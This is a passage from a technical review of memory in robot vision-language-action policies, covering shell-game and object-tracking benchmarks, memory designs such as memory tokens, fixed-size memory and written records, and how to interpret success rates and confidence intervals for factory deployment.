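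They also built VET-Bench, released in March 2026, which uses computer-generated videos about 12 seconds long. Half show a ball under cups, and half show a playing card that someone turns face down and shuffles. Each video has three identical objects and five swaps, and no single frame shows which object is the target or which two are trading places. Every existing model they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34%. With only two objects, the models still did no better than guessing.

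Most models were nearly perfect on videos with no swaps, so they could remember a location. A single swap sharply lowered their scores, which soon settled at chance as the number of swaps increased. Gemini 3 Pro often wrote an orderly list of swaps that did not match the video. It sometimes described a long series of swaps in videos that had none, although it nearly always answered correctly when asked where the ball started.

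These errors suggest that the models fail mainly at detecting the swaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored near chance on VET-Bench but 56% on VideoReasonBench, which uses similar games with arrows drawn on the frames to mark each swap.

Liu and Lee also give a theoretical reason why a VLM should struggle to answer in one go. Each swap is a permutation, a rearrangement of the objects, and the final arrangement combines all of them in order:

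π = π_T ∘ … ∘ π₂ ∘ π₁

They prove that for five or more identical objects, deciding whether every object ends up back where it started is NC¹-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer, the type of network inside a VLM, has a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that when such a network answers in one pass, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class defined by fixed-depth circuits. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe, no fixed-depth transformer can track five or more objects through arbitrarily long videos without intermediate steps.

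The theorem does not explain the scores, because the models failed with two or three objects and a few swaps. With two objects, the model only has to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is a problem in TC⁰. The theorem does support letting the model write down intermediate positions as a remedy, since each written step gives the network another pass.

Using only generated text, Liu and Lee trained Molmo2, which could already track objects in video, to write out the objects' positions over time before answering. It scored over 90% on VET-Bench. Training on final answers alone did not teach a model the game, even with plenty of training. The method slows a robot down, because the arm has to wait while the model writes. The models in these tests all predate GPT-6, so the newest VLMs may score differently.

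### Three cups and a simulated arm

A robot must also reach for the cup. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIKASA-Robo, a set of 32 simulated tasks that require memory, designed for agents that learn by trial and error. In its shell game, the robot sees a ball, three cups cover the scene and stay in place, and the robot has to touch, push or pick up the cup covering the ball.

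*MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, October 2026) expanded this to 90 tasks, each with a written instruction and 250 demonstrations. One instruction is "Observe which cup hides the ball, wait, then touch that cup." Some of the new games shuffle the cups. In another, the cups cover balls of different colours, and a lamp then shows which colour to find.

The researchers measure each task's delay as an "information gap", the time from when the cue is last available to the start of the phase in which the arm has to act on it. The arm takes ten steps per second.

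| Shell game | Do the cups move? | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, push, or match the lamp | No | 0 steps |
| Shuffled, short version | Yes | 28 steps (2.8 seconds) |
| Shuffled, long version | Yes | 250 steps (25 seconds) |

The robot needs memory even when the gap is zero, because the arm reaches for the cup after the ball has disappeared. Among the VLAs that Cherepanov and colleagues reviewed, the longest fixed window of past images was 16 frames, shorter than the gap in either shuffled version.

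A baseline arm that moved at random succeeded once in 4,500 rollouts across the 90 tasks. Random movement therefore almost never passes these tests, so a score near 33% on a three-cup game suggests that the arm can make the movement but is guessing which cup to choose.

π0.5 was fine-tuned on 14 of the tasks and given only the current images and the arm's state. Seven of those tasks involve choosing one item from three, five or six. π0.5 succeeded in 33 of the 140 rollouts on these seven, close to the roughly 35 expected from an arm that always guessed and never fumbled. In the one shell game among them, the long shuffled version with the lamp, it succeeded in 7 of 20. This does not prove that π0.5 was guessing, since a clumsy arm with some memory could score the same.

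The benchmark also has a flaw that could inflate other policies' scores. On six tasks, including the three shell games with a lamp, the simulator's output contains the answer at every step. π0.5 never received that data, but a policy that did could succeed without remembering anything, and readers could not tell this from its score.

### The arm's position as a memory

Memoryless π0.5 seems to exceed the one-in-three limit in the shell game where the arm pushes the cup and the cups stay put. It succeeded in 93% of 100 rollouts, and a second copy succeeded in 95%. When Cherepanov and colleagues reran both copies with the arm taking a new image after every movement instead of every eight, success fell to 28% and 33%.

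The likely explanation is that π0.5 computes its first chunk of movements while the ball is still visible, and the arm continues with that chunk as the cup comes down. By the next image, the arm is already moving toward the correct cup, so the policy can use the arm's position to choose the cup. The one-in-three limit applies only if the image looks the same wherever the ball is, which is no longer true once the arm has moved. To test memory properly, the tester has to keep the arm still until the ball is hidden and then make the policy compute a new chunk.

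*μVLA*, a study of memory by an overlapping group of researchers, also uses the pushing game. Its gain on that game is hard to interpret because a model can score high without memory.

### Memory tokens

*μVLA* (2026) adds memory to a faster-running variant of OpenVLA. The researchers insert 64 vectors, called memory tokens, into the network's input. At each step the network updates them from the current image, the arm's state and the instruction, and passes them to the next step. In training, the correction for an error at one step also adjusts what the network stored at the step before. The researchers keep the planned movements out of the tokens' updates, because the network could otherwise fill its memory with copies of its own actions.

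They trained on five MIKASA-Robo tasks and ran 100 rollouts of each. The last column shows results for a memoryless version that always receives the rollout's first image along with the current one.

| Task | No memory | Memory tokens | No memory, plus first image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the cup with the ball | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| Touch the cube of the colour shown earlier | 4% | 93% | 96% |
| Touch the object of the shape and colour shown earlier | 3% | 86% | 91% |
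| Push a cube to a target, then return it | 83% | 99% | 94% |
| Deflect a rolling ball | 36% | 47% | 45% |
| Average | 42% | 84% | 85% |

Most of the gain comes from tasks that require remembering a colour or shape. To check that the network used its memory, the researchers replaced the memory tokens with random noise, and success on the colour task fell from 94% to 9%. The shell game contributes little to the gain because the version without memory already scored 83%, probably with help from the arm's position. *μVLA* describes these cups as shuffled, but the benchmark's description of the task has no shuffle. Its 23 test tasks include no game with moving cups.

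In two shell games that were not part of training, the arm has to touch the cup or pick it up. The version with memory tokens scored 0% on both, and the version that always had the first image scored at most 1%. Since the second version could always see the ball's place, the failures most likely came from the unfamiliar movement rather than from forgetting.

The memory also fades over longer delays. Training used delays of one to five steps. When the researchers lengthened the delay to 20 steps in the colour task, the best version's success rate fell by about three quarters. Another version, trained with corrections across eight steps instead of two, had a success rate between 31% and 38% at every delay up to 100 steps.

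Cherepanov and colleagues report a related test with memory tokens that update once per chunk. They lengthened the delay in the lamp game and kept the cups still. Two versions scored 30% and 32%, about the same as guessing among three cups. Both training runs stopped early, so the result is weak evidence against the method. Remembering three pairs of colours and places may be harder than remembering one colour.

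Adding memory barely lowered the success rate on LIBERO, where the tasks don't need it. The version with eight-step corrections scored 96.2%, against 97.1% for the memoryless original. But it has to compute a new chunk after every movement, as it did in training. When it carried out eight movements at a time, its success on the Goal suite fell from 96.6% to 35.8%. In simulation, computing at every step cut the control rate from about 21 movements per second to 9.

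### A swap on a real table

In November 2026, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models*, tested tracking on a physical robot, a two-armed Unitree G1-D. Each game uses three identical blue cups and one or two red blocks. They trained four versions of the same WAM on 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks. The versions differ only in what they receive from the past:

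- nothing
- the first image and up to seven recent ones
- every past image, sampled once or twice a second
- a summary of fixed size, the method they propose

Each of the six conditions had 20 trials. To succeed, the robot had to lift the correct cup and put it down to the right of the block.

| Condition | No history | Recent images | All images | Fixed-size memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block covered, robot acts at once | 6 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
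| The same, after a 10-second pause | 7 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| A person drives the arm towards a wrong cup | 0 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| Block uncovered, then covered by another cup | 4 | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| Two cups swapped after the covering | 6 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Two blocks, uncovered in the order of covering | 7 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

In the swap condition, a person covers the block and swaps two of the cups, and the robot starts within about a second. The three versions with some history each succeeded 17 or 18 times. In all seven of their failures, the robot lifted the cup that now stood at the block's original place, apparently because it had remembered that place but missed the swap. The version without history succeeded 6 times, as expected from guessing.

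In the order task, the person places cups over two blocks and an empty spot in random order, and the robot has to uncover the blocks in the order they disappeared. The first image shows where the blocks are but not which one will disappear first, so the robot must remember the sequence of events. All three versions with history nearly always succeeded, even though the cup over the empty spot could come between the other two, and their only failure was a handling error.

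When a person pushed the arm, the version without history lifted the cup beside the arm's new position in all 20 trials, which supports the idea that an arm's position can serve as memory. The version with recent images made the same mistake in 8 trials.

### Why a short window fails after a long pause

In the pause test, the version with recent images receives one image per second from the past seven seconds. After a 10-second pause, all seven images show three cups standing still. The first image of the rollout doesn't help either, because the block appears only after the rollout begins. Nothing in the input shows which cup covered the block, and the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, close to guessing. A longer window would have the same problem after a longer pause.

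Keeping every image preserves the evidence but slows the robot. With all past images, the robot chose the right cup in all 20 trials after the pause but fumbled the grasp in 6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fumbles to waiting time, since each chunk of actions moves the arm for about 2.1 seconds but computing the next one took over three seconds.

Their fixed-size memory is a set of 16 square tables of numbers, about one megabyte in total, that the model updates as images arrive. The model divides each image into 120 patches. For each patch it computes a key k, which encodes what the patch looks like and where it is in the image, and a value v, which encodes what to store. A new image first fades the old contents slightly, and then each patch corrects the table S:

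S ← αS, once per image

S ← S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ, once per patch

The factor α sets how much of the old memory survives, and β sets how strongly to write. The term Sᵀk is the value that the table currently returns for that key. The update therefore writes only the difference between the new value and the one already stored. Since each key has length 1, the table afterwards returns

(1 − β) × old value + β × new value

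If a patch has not changed, the correction is close to zero, so ten seconds of still cups add almost nothing to the memory. If the scene changes, the new value replaces part or all of the old one. This may be why the memory tracked the block correctly in all 20 trials in which a person uncovered the block and covered it with a different cup. The version with every past image lifted the original cup in 12 of those trials, although its images showed both events.

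To choose the robot's next movements, the model computes a key from each patch of the current image and looks up the matching value. For a patch showing a blue cup, it can retrieve what the memory holds for that place, such as a red block. The result is always the size of one image, however long the rollout has lasted.

The method is less effective on other kinds of memory. On six simulated tasks, the fixed-size memory succeeded in 21.3% of rollouts, compared with 7.7% with no history and 18.3% with recent images. Much of the gain came from a task in which the robot covers three coloured blocks with cups and then uncovers them in the order red, green, blue. The fixed-size memory succeeded in 49 of 50 rollouts on that task, while no version succeeded in more than 13 of 50 on any other. It never succeeded on two tasks that required counting or copying a demonstrated order.

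### What the cups leave out

A robot that handles one swap may not have learned to track. With three cups, the block has three possible starting places and the person can swap three different pairs, which makes nine cases. The 100 demonstrations cover each case about 11 times on average, so a policy could learn which cup to lift in each case without following a moving cup. Two swaps make 27 cases and five swaps make 729, so a tester could train a robot on one or two swaps and test it on five. None of the robot studies above did this. The tests with the pause, the pushed arm and the second covering used situations missing from training, but their cups never changed places.

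Tracking also depends on how often the model receives an image. When objects look identical, a model can match them between two images only if none moves more than half the distance between neighbouring objects. Liu and Lee designed VET-Bench to meet this condition by making each swap last two seconds, so that one image per second is just enough. A robot that samples at that rate cannot reliably follow a faster swap, however good its memory. Zhang and colleagues sampled twice a second in the swap task, and note that their method can miss brief events between images.

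The games also make it obvious what to remember. The table holds a few cups and a block or ball, little happens besides the hiding, and the demonstrations always end with the robot lifting, touching or pushing the right cup. In a kitchen, an arm may push a jar behind a cereal box while reaching for something else, and someone may ask for the jar ten minutes later. The policy would need to remember where the jar and everything else on the counter were, without knowing which of them would matter. None of these robot tests has more than three cups, so they don't show how many hidden objects a fixed-size memory can hold.

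Tracking a hidden object is also harder when the robot moves, because the fixed-size memory stores visual information by its position in the image. If the camera turns, the block's stored position no longer matches the cup's position in the image. Larger benchmarks include hidden objects among other tests of memory, as in RoboMME's Permanence tasks and RoboMemArena's shell game.

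## RoboMME and LIBERO-Mem: remembering what has been done

In a shell game, the robot loses sight of an object. In other tasks every object stays in view, but the image doesn't show what the robot has already done. Suppose someone tells a robot to pick up a bowl twice. The bowl is on its plate before the first lift, between the lifts and after the second. The robot should lift it in the first two cases and stop in the third, but the image is the same each time. A policy without memory may therefore stop after one lift or keep lifting.

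Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, define exactly when a task needs memory. Let o and o′ be what the robot observes at two moments, h and h′ the events that led up to each, and g the instruction. The task needs memory if, for some pair of moments,

d(o, o′) ≤ ε and π\*(· | h, g) ≠ π\*(· | h′, g)

Here d measures how different the two observations are, ε is a small threshold, and π\* is the best possible policy. The condition holds when two moments look alike but require different movements. A task doesn't meet it just by being long, since finished steps often stay visible.

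### LIBERO-Mem: identical bowls with different histories

Chung, Hanyu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation*, built ten simulated tasks of four kinds that meet this condition, with 100 training demonstrations per task.

| Kind | Example | What one image leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object motion | Pick up the bowl and put it back on the plate | Whether a bowl in mid-air is on its way up or down |
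| Object sequence | Do this three, five or seven times | How many lifts are done |
| Object relation | Swap two identical bowls, using a spare plate | Which bowl is which |
| Object occlusion | Put the cream cheese in the nearest basket, then move that basket to the centre | Which basket holds the cheese |

In the swap task, plates 1 and 2 start with a bowl each and plate 3 starts empty. The robot moves the first bowl to plate 3, the second to plate 1, and then the first to plate 2. A different plate is empty before each move, so a policy without memory could learn all three moves. But the finished scene looks the same as the starting one, so the policy would begin the swap again. Reordering three bowls from left to right has the same problem.

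LIBERO-Mem divides each task into subgoals, such as "bowl lifted" and then "bowl on plate", and the score is the share of subgoals completed. This score does not penalise a robot that continues after it should stop. *AgentMem* (2026) therefore also reports a stricter score, which requires the final goal to hold and allows no extra repetitions.

The first results were very low. π0 completed 5.0% of subgoals on average, all of them in the task of lifting one bowl and putting it back. It scored 50% on that task, the same as a policy that lifted the bowl every time and never put it down. On the two tasks with a bottle, no model completed even the first subgoal. Lifting a bottle for the first time needs no memory, so those failures must have another cause.

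Chung and colleagues propose a memory organised by object. Their model, Embodied-SlotSSM, summarises each image in 16 vectors called slots, and training encourages each slot to represent one object. The slots for a new image start from those for the previous image, so that a slot stays with the same bowl even if another bowl looks identical. A small recurrent network then updates a running state for each slot. Sixteen slots per image take far less computation than the 256 vectors that OpenVLA uses, which makes a long history practical.

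The version tested completed 14.8% of subgoals on LIBERO-Mem, even though the researchers gave it the current subgoal in words, such as "bowl 1 on plate 3". The same design averaged 83.0% on LIBERO's ordinary Goal suite, so it could handle bowls and plates. Chung and colleagues call it a weak baseline, and its result doesn't show much about whether object-by-object memory works.

Later policies did much better, though part of the gain did not come from memory. According to *HeLM* (2026), memoryless π0.5 scored 36.5%, more than twice the slot model's score, and adding a text memory raised it to 58.5%. The paper explains that with the older π0 controlling the arm, execution failures would have hidden any effect of memory. *Tiny Recursive Policy* (2026) reports that a policy carrying its internal state from one decision to the next completed 59.7% of subgoals, against about 41% for the best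 other method it tested.

### RoboMME: four things to remember

Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) built *RoboMME* to compare kinds of memory on equal terms. It has 16 simulated tasks in four suites, with 100 demonstrations per task. Many tasks begin with a video that the robot has to use later.

| Suite | What the robot must remember | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | How often something has happened | Swing a cube between two targets a given number of times |
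| Permanence | Where a hidden object is | Uncover the red cube after containers have covered all the cubes |
| Reference | Which object or place was meant | Pick up the cubes that were briefly highlighted |
| Imitation | How a movement went | Trace the same path as in the video |

Dai and colleagues added memory to π0.5 in 14 ways, which belong to three kinds:

- Written summaries. A separate VLM receives the current image and the list of steps it has written so far, and writes the next step. π0.5 gets that sentence along with its instruction. One version adds the target's coordinates in the image.
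- Stored visual features. The policy receives pieces of earlier images, either from 32 evenly spaced frames or from the patches that changed most.
- Recurrent state. A block of numbers of fixed size changes with every new image, much like the fixed-size memory in the cup games.

Every version had a memory budget of 512 tokens, the units in which the network takes in text and images. The researchers also tried three ways of feeding visual and recurrent memory into the network. For stored features, the best one used the memory to adjust the action head without changing the VLM's processing.

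The table gives success rates for the best version of each kind and for MemER, an earlier method in which a VLM saves key images and writes the next step.

| Memory | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0.5) | 28.8% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| Written steps | 44.6% | 19.6% | 25.2% | 26.6% | 29.0% |
| Written steps with coordinates | 38.0% | 39.3% | 31.6% | 21.9% | 32.7% |
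| Stored visual features | 65.2% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Recurrent state | 36.0% | 23.0% | 19.7% | 10.8% | 22.4% |
| MemER | 48.8% | 53.2% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 42.4% |
| People, choosing from a menu | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

The people in the last row watched clips and chose each next action, which a program then carried out without handling errors, so their score measures only memory and judgement. They still tended to lose count when they had to swing a cube a given number of times, and succeeded in 80% of those rollouts.

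Stored features have the best average, but results vary widely between tasks within a suite. In Counting, the robot put the right number of cubes in a bin in 78% of rollouts with plain written steps and 40% with stored features. When it had to swing a cube back and forth, it succeeded in 5% with written steps and 92% with stored features. A cube dropping into a bin is a clear event that a VLM can write down, but there is no clear break between one swing and the next.

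By contrast, stored features scored 25.1% on permanence, not far above the 17.0% scored without memory, even though the earlier images showed where each cube was. The method reduces each frame to a four-by-four grid, which may have been too coarse. MemER, which keeps whole key images, scored about twice as high. But when the containers also swapped places, none of the methods in the table passed 40%.

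Recurrent memory did worst, at 22.4%. Dai and colleagues attribute this to unstable fine-tuning, caused by attaching a few recurrent layers to a network that had learned without them. A recurrent memory built into the model differently worked in the cup games, so this result is weak evidence against recurrent memory in general.

A small test on a real arm showed a similar pattern. In 40 rollouts each, π0.5 succeeded 4 times without memory, 19 times with written steps and 25 times with stored features. Written steps worked better for putting away a given number of fruits (9 of 10 against 6), and stored features worked better for copying a drawn pattern (8 of 10 against 2).

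### Whether one kind of memory wins

Dai and colleagues concluded that no kind of memory works best on every task, and suggested combining different kinds. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) combined two kinds of visual memory and reached 49.2%, but on Counting and Permanence the combination did worse than one of the two alone.

*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) did far better with a simpler design. It gives the VLM the recent history as ordinary video with time stamps and has no separate memory. A minute of history takes up about 5,600 of the 262,000 tokens the VLM can accept. The VLM writes one sentence about the current step, and information about the past reaches the arm only through the network's internal signals for that sentence. SimpleMemVLA scored 88.3% on RoboMME, one of four memory benchmarks on which it set a new record.

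Yin and colleagues argue that other memory designs fail because they have to select what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. They rebuilt three rival designs (retrieving selected images, compressing them, and keeping a recurrent state) on the same VLM, and the best reached 31.5%. This comparison probably understates how well the rival designs can perform. Dai and colleagues got 44.5% from evenly spaced frames on an older model, and EvoMem-VLA later reached 82.0% with a compact memory of changes in the scene.

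Written records caught up in November, when *ReflexMem* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.9% with a plain list of counts, locations and finished steps. Small image-processing programs update the list many times a second, and a language model or a fixed template turns it into the next instruction. The speed matters because a lamp may blink for only 0.3 seconds. Zhong and colleagues calculated that a perfect detector run once per action chunk would count the blinks correctly in only 8.6% of cases.

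The list also has to record what happened, which can differ from what the robot tried to do. If the arm misses a button and the memory records a press, every later decision relies on a wrong count. ReflexMem therefore adds a step only after checking the images or the arm's measured movement. When the researchers replaced the check with a timer, success on RoboMME fell from 80.9% to 47.0%.

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general model with no training on the benchmark. The model had the whole episode in its context and chose every gripper position. It succeeded in 92.1% of the 800 test episodes, slightly above the human score, although the people did not have to control the arm. Astra scored 79.1% in another system, where it directed a policy trained on RoboMME.

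The best video memory, the best written record and a general model with the full history now score within five points of one another. The kind of memory matters less than the early results suggested. The successful designs all still have a record of the deciding event, such as a blink or a missed press, when the robot needs it.

### Longer tasks and a mixture of memories

The 26 simulated tasks in *RoboMemArena* (Lei, Song and colleagues, May 2026) average 1,076 time steps, about twice the RoboMME average. Each has several subtasks, and 104 of the 151 subtasks depend on something the current image doesn't show. A rollout succeeds only if it passes a check at every stage. Memoryless π0.5 succeeded in 21.5% of rollouts. In tasks with drawers, it often reopened a drawer it had already searched, because a closed drawer looks the same whether or not it has been searched.

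The researchers' system, PrediMem, reached 38.5%. It uses a VLM to plan each subtask from the last five frames and a growing store of key images. Without the store, success was 17.7%, lower than with no planner. With GPT-5.4 as the planner, it was lower still, at 8.7%. A system whose planner loses track of what has been done can evidently perform worse than a policy that only reacts to the image.

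Lei and colleagues also ran five tasks on a real two-armed robot, with ten rollouts of each. Average success was 20% for π0.5, 40% for MemER and 52% for PrediMem. The longest task, copying a person who makes breakfast, takes about three minutes. PrediMem completed it once in ten attempts, while π0.5 and MemER never did.

HIDE, a September 2026 benchmark by Shi and colleagues, has 15 simulated tasks in three groups: counting repetitions, recalling an earlier state of the scene, and tracking which steps are done. Their policy, SEEK, has three kinds of memory: a window of recent interactions, a search for the most relevant older interaction, and a counter that advances when the policy predicts that a step is complete. Used alone, the counter was best for repetitions, the search for recall, and the window for progress. The main finding is that all three together scored highest in every group,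 averaging 62.9%, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier method, SAM2Act+.

The gain is clearest on pressing a button a given number of times, where SEEK succeeded in 92% of rollouts and the same base policy without memory succeeded in 16%. On a real arm, SEEK averaged 89% over four tasks with 25 rollouts each, compared with 47% for SAM2Act+ and 13% for π0.5.

But the base policy mattered even more than the memory. RVT-2, which has no memory but builds a 3D view of the scene, averaged 42.9%, while *μVLA*, which adds memory tokens to a variant of OpenVLA, averaged 18.1%.

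### Supplying the missing fact

A robot may fail a memory test because it did not retain the information it needed or because it carried out the right action badly. The direct way to find out which is to give the policy that information. Three of the four benchmarks include such a test.

| Benchmark | No memory | Correct next step supplied | Share of failures that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Mem (subgoals) | 5.0% | 14.8% | 10% |
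| RoboMemArena (whole tasks) | 21.5% | 46.1% | 31% |
| RoboMME (whole tasks) | 17.9% | 84.1% | 81% |

The LIBERO-Mem row compares two different models, so it is only a rough guide. The other two rows use π0.5 for the movements throughout. On RoboMME, most failures come from missing information. On RoboMemArena, more than half of the rollouts still fail when a perfect planner names every step. The tasks average nearly six subtasks and errors compound, so the arm only has to fail about one subtask in eight to produce that result. PrediMem's 38.5% is therefore closer than it looks to the limit set by the arm.

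When π0.5 is given the correct steps, its remaining failures on RoboMME are concentrated in a few tasks. It inserted a peg as shown in a video in only 15.6% of rollouts, and pressed a button at the moment a moving cube reached its target in 49.7%. Zhong and colleagues identified the five tasks where execution limited the policy, and it averaged 56.9% on them. They then added short motion programs, written by a coding agent, to help the policy on nine of the 16 tasks. With the correct steps and these programs, success over the whole benchmark rose to 96.0%, so nearly all the failures that remained with correct steps alone were problems of movement.

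The control can also overstate the role of memory, because a supplied step may give the policy more than a reminder. In RoboMME, the 84.1% comes from steps that include the target's coordinates. Correct steps without coordinates gave 49.6%. In the task of finding a cube that a video shows going under a container, success was 98.8% with coordinates and 33.1% without. "Pick up the container that hides the red cube" is a correct step, but it doesn't say which container that is, which is the one thing the robot has to remember. The coordinates supply this information and also save the policy from having to find the target, as the red dot did in BEHAVIOR-Spatial.

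A policy can also succeed on a memory task without memory. One HIDE task is to weigh a pepper and then put it in the container it did not come from. A policy without memory should have to guess between two containers, yet GR00T N1.7, which Shi and colleagues list among the policies without memory, succeeded in 24 of 25 rollouts. SEEK, which has memory, succeeded in 6. GR00T N1.7 must have inferred the right container from the scene or the arm's position.

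Yin and colleagues tested memory by changing the recorded history while leaving the present scene alone, so the test doesn't rely on the success rate. When they masked one completed pick-and-place in the video, the policy's count dropped by exactly one. When they replaced the part that showed the target with video from another rollout, the arm went to the target in the substituted video.

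## What a success rate says about reliability

The benchmarks so far test whether a policy has an ability, such as telling left from right or counting its own steps. Anyone putting a robot to work also needs to know how often it will fail. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA on November 10, 2026, and the model's best-known result comes from working car factories. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoid robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers on Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany. One model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. In this project, which is still a proof of concept, the robots succeeded 96% of the time, or failed once in 25 attempts.

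### What counts as an attempt

*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. Neither outlet reports whether a second grasp or human help still counted as a success. Each of these details could change what 96% means.

Suppose a robot's first grasp works 80% of the time, and a second try works equally often. If testers count both tries as one attempt, the robot scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 96%. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time without a second try gets the same score, even though it is much better.

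A success rate also depends on the unit it counts. The robots had to pick the brackets in the order the line needed them, so a container is useful only if all its brackets are right. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, all three brackets in a set would be right about 88% of the time, because errors compound across steps as they do in a CALVIN chain.

### What one factory station required

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the requirements for the company's humanoid robot at a BMW plant in Spartanburg, in the United States. The robot had to load three sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture, each to within 5 millimetres. A full cycle could take 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. The targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and to need no human to pause or reset the robot. Figure published these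 targets, but not the accuracy or the number of interventions that the robot achieved.

At 84 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has about 428 cycles. A robot that succeeded in 96% of them would fail about 17 times per shift, and one that succeeded in 99% would fail about 4 times. To fail only once per shift, a robot would need to succeed in about 99.8% of cycles. The 96% figure comes from the Mercedes job, which is different, so it does not show how that robot would do at this station, but it suggests how far a good pilot result can be from a shift without trouble.

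Factories also measure speed and downtime. TMEP, a programme at the University of Tennessee that advises manufacturers, gives the usual formula for overall equipment effectiveness:

effectiveness = availability × performance × quality

Availability is the share of planned time in which the machine runs, quality is the share of good pieces, and performance is the ideal cycle time multiplied by the number of pieces and divided by the running time. The product of the three is called overall equipment effectiveness, and a score of 85% or more counts as world class. A success rate mostly measures quality. If quality is 96%, the product of availability and performance has to be about 89% for the overall score to reach 85%.

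BMW Group reports that the robot at Spartanburg moved more than 90,000 parts in around 1,250 operating hours. At three parts per cycle, that is 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at 84 seconds each. This gives a rough performance estimate of about 56%. The operating hours may include time spent waiting for the line, so the robot itself may have worked faster than this estimate suggests.

### What 20 rollouts can show

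A success rate from a small test is only an estimate of the policy's true rate. Testers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula takes the measured rate and adds and subtracts a margin. For 19 successes in 20 rollouts it gives 85% to 105%, and no robot can succeed more than 100% of the time. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

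[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of rollouts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The extra terms pull the estimate strongly towards 50% when n is small, but have almost no effect when n is large.

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
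| 24 of 25 | 96% | 80% to 99% |
| 96 of 100 | 96% | 90% to 98% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 96% | 95% to 97% |

The Mercedes figure could fit any of the last three rows. With 25 trials, the robots' true failure rate could be as high as one in five or lower than one in a hundred.

Comparing policies takes even more rollouts, because both scores are uncertain. A tester needs about 430 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 95% and 90%. Most of the tests on physical arms in earlier sections had between 10 and 50 rollouts per condition, which is enough to detect a fall from 80% to 30% but not to rank two good policies.

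### Proving 99%

A test with no failures is the quickest way to show high reliability. If a robot's true success rate is 99%, the chance that it completes n rollouts in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. A tester who sees 299 successes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99%. Showing 99.9% with the same confidence takes 2,995 rollouts without a failure. At 84 seconds per rollout, the two tests would take about 7 and 70 hours.

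Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 rollouts if none fail, 473 if one fails, and 628 if two fail. The robot has to be considerably better than 99% to be likely to pass, since one with a true success rate of 99.9% would still fail at least once in 299 rollouts about a quarter of the time.

These numbers are valid only if every rollout is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet at work. If a tester sets up ten scenes and runs each one 30 times, the 300 rollouts sample only ten scenes. Suppose the robot always fails in one kind of scene, which makes up a tenth of its future work, and succeeds in all others. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten scenes is of that kind. The robot would then succeed in all 300 rollouts, which would seem to prove a 99% success rate, when its true rate is 90%.

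### The mix of scenes

The average success rate also depends on how often each kind of scene comes up. In a 2025 study of a two-armed robot, Zhang and colleagues tested π0 and ACT, a small policy that learns a single task from scratch. The table shows both policies' success rates on two household tasks.

| Task | Objects | ACT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a dish with a sponge | Placed as in training | 86% | 87% |
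| | Moved at random | 36% | 85% |
| | Moved, and of unfamiliar kinds | 12% | 81% |
| Put a sponge in a pot | Placed as in training | 85% | 83% |
| | Moved at random | 32% | 80% |
| | Moved, and of unfamiliar kinds | 10% | 73% |

Under training conditions, the two policies have nearly the same success rate. If the dish or sponge had moved in one rollout out of five, ACT's success rate on the dish task would be 76% and π0's 87%. If one of them had moved in every rollout, π0 would succeed more than twice as often as ACT. None of these figures is either policy's true reliability, which depends on how often objects move in the kitchen where it is used.

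ACT takes no language instruction. Each task has its own copy of the model, so 85% success on "put the sponge in the pot" shows only that the copy can repeat that routine. It would act the same whatever the instruction, as would the LIBERO policies that succeeded with the words removed.

A robot can take much longer to complete a task even when its success rate barely changes. On the dish task, π0's successful rollouts took 15 seconds on average with familiar objects and 34 seconds with unfamiliar ones, while its success rate fell only from 87% to 81%. At a station that allows 37 seconds for loading, the slower average would leave almost no time to correct a mistake.

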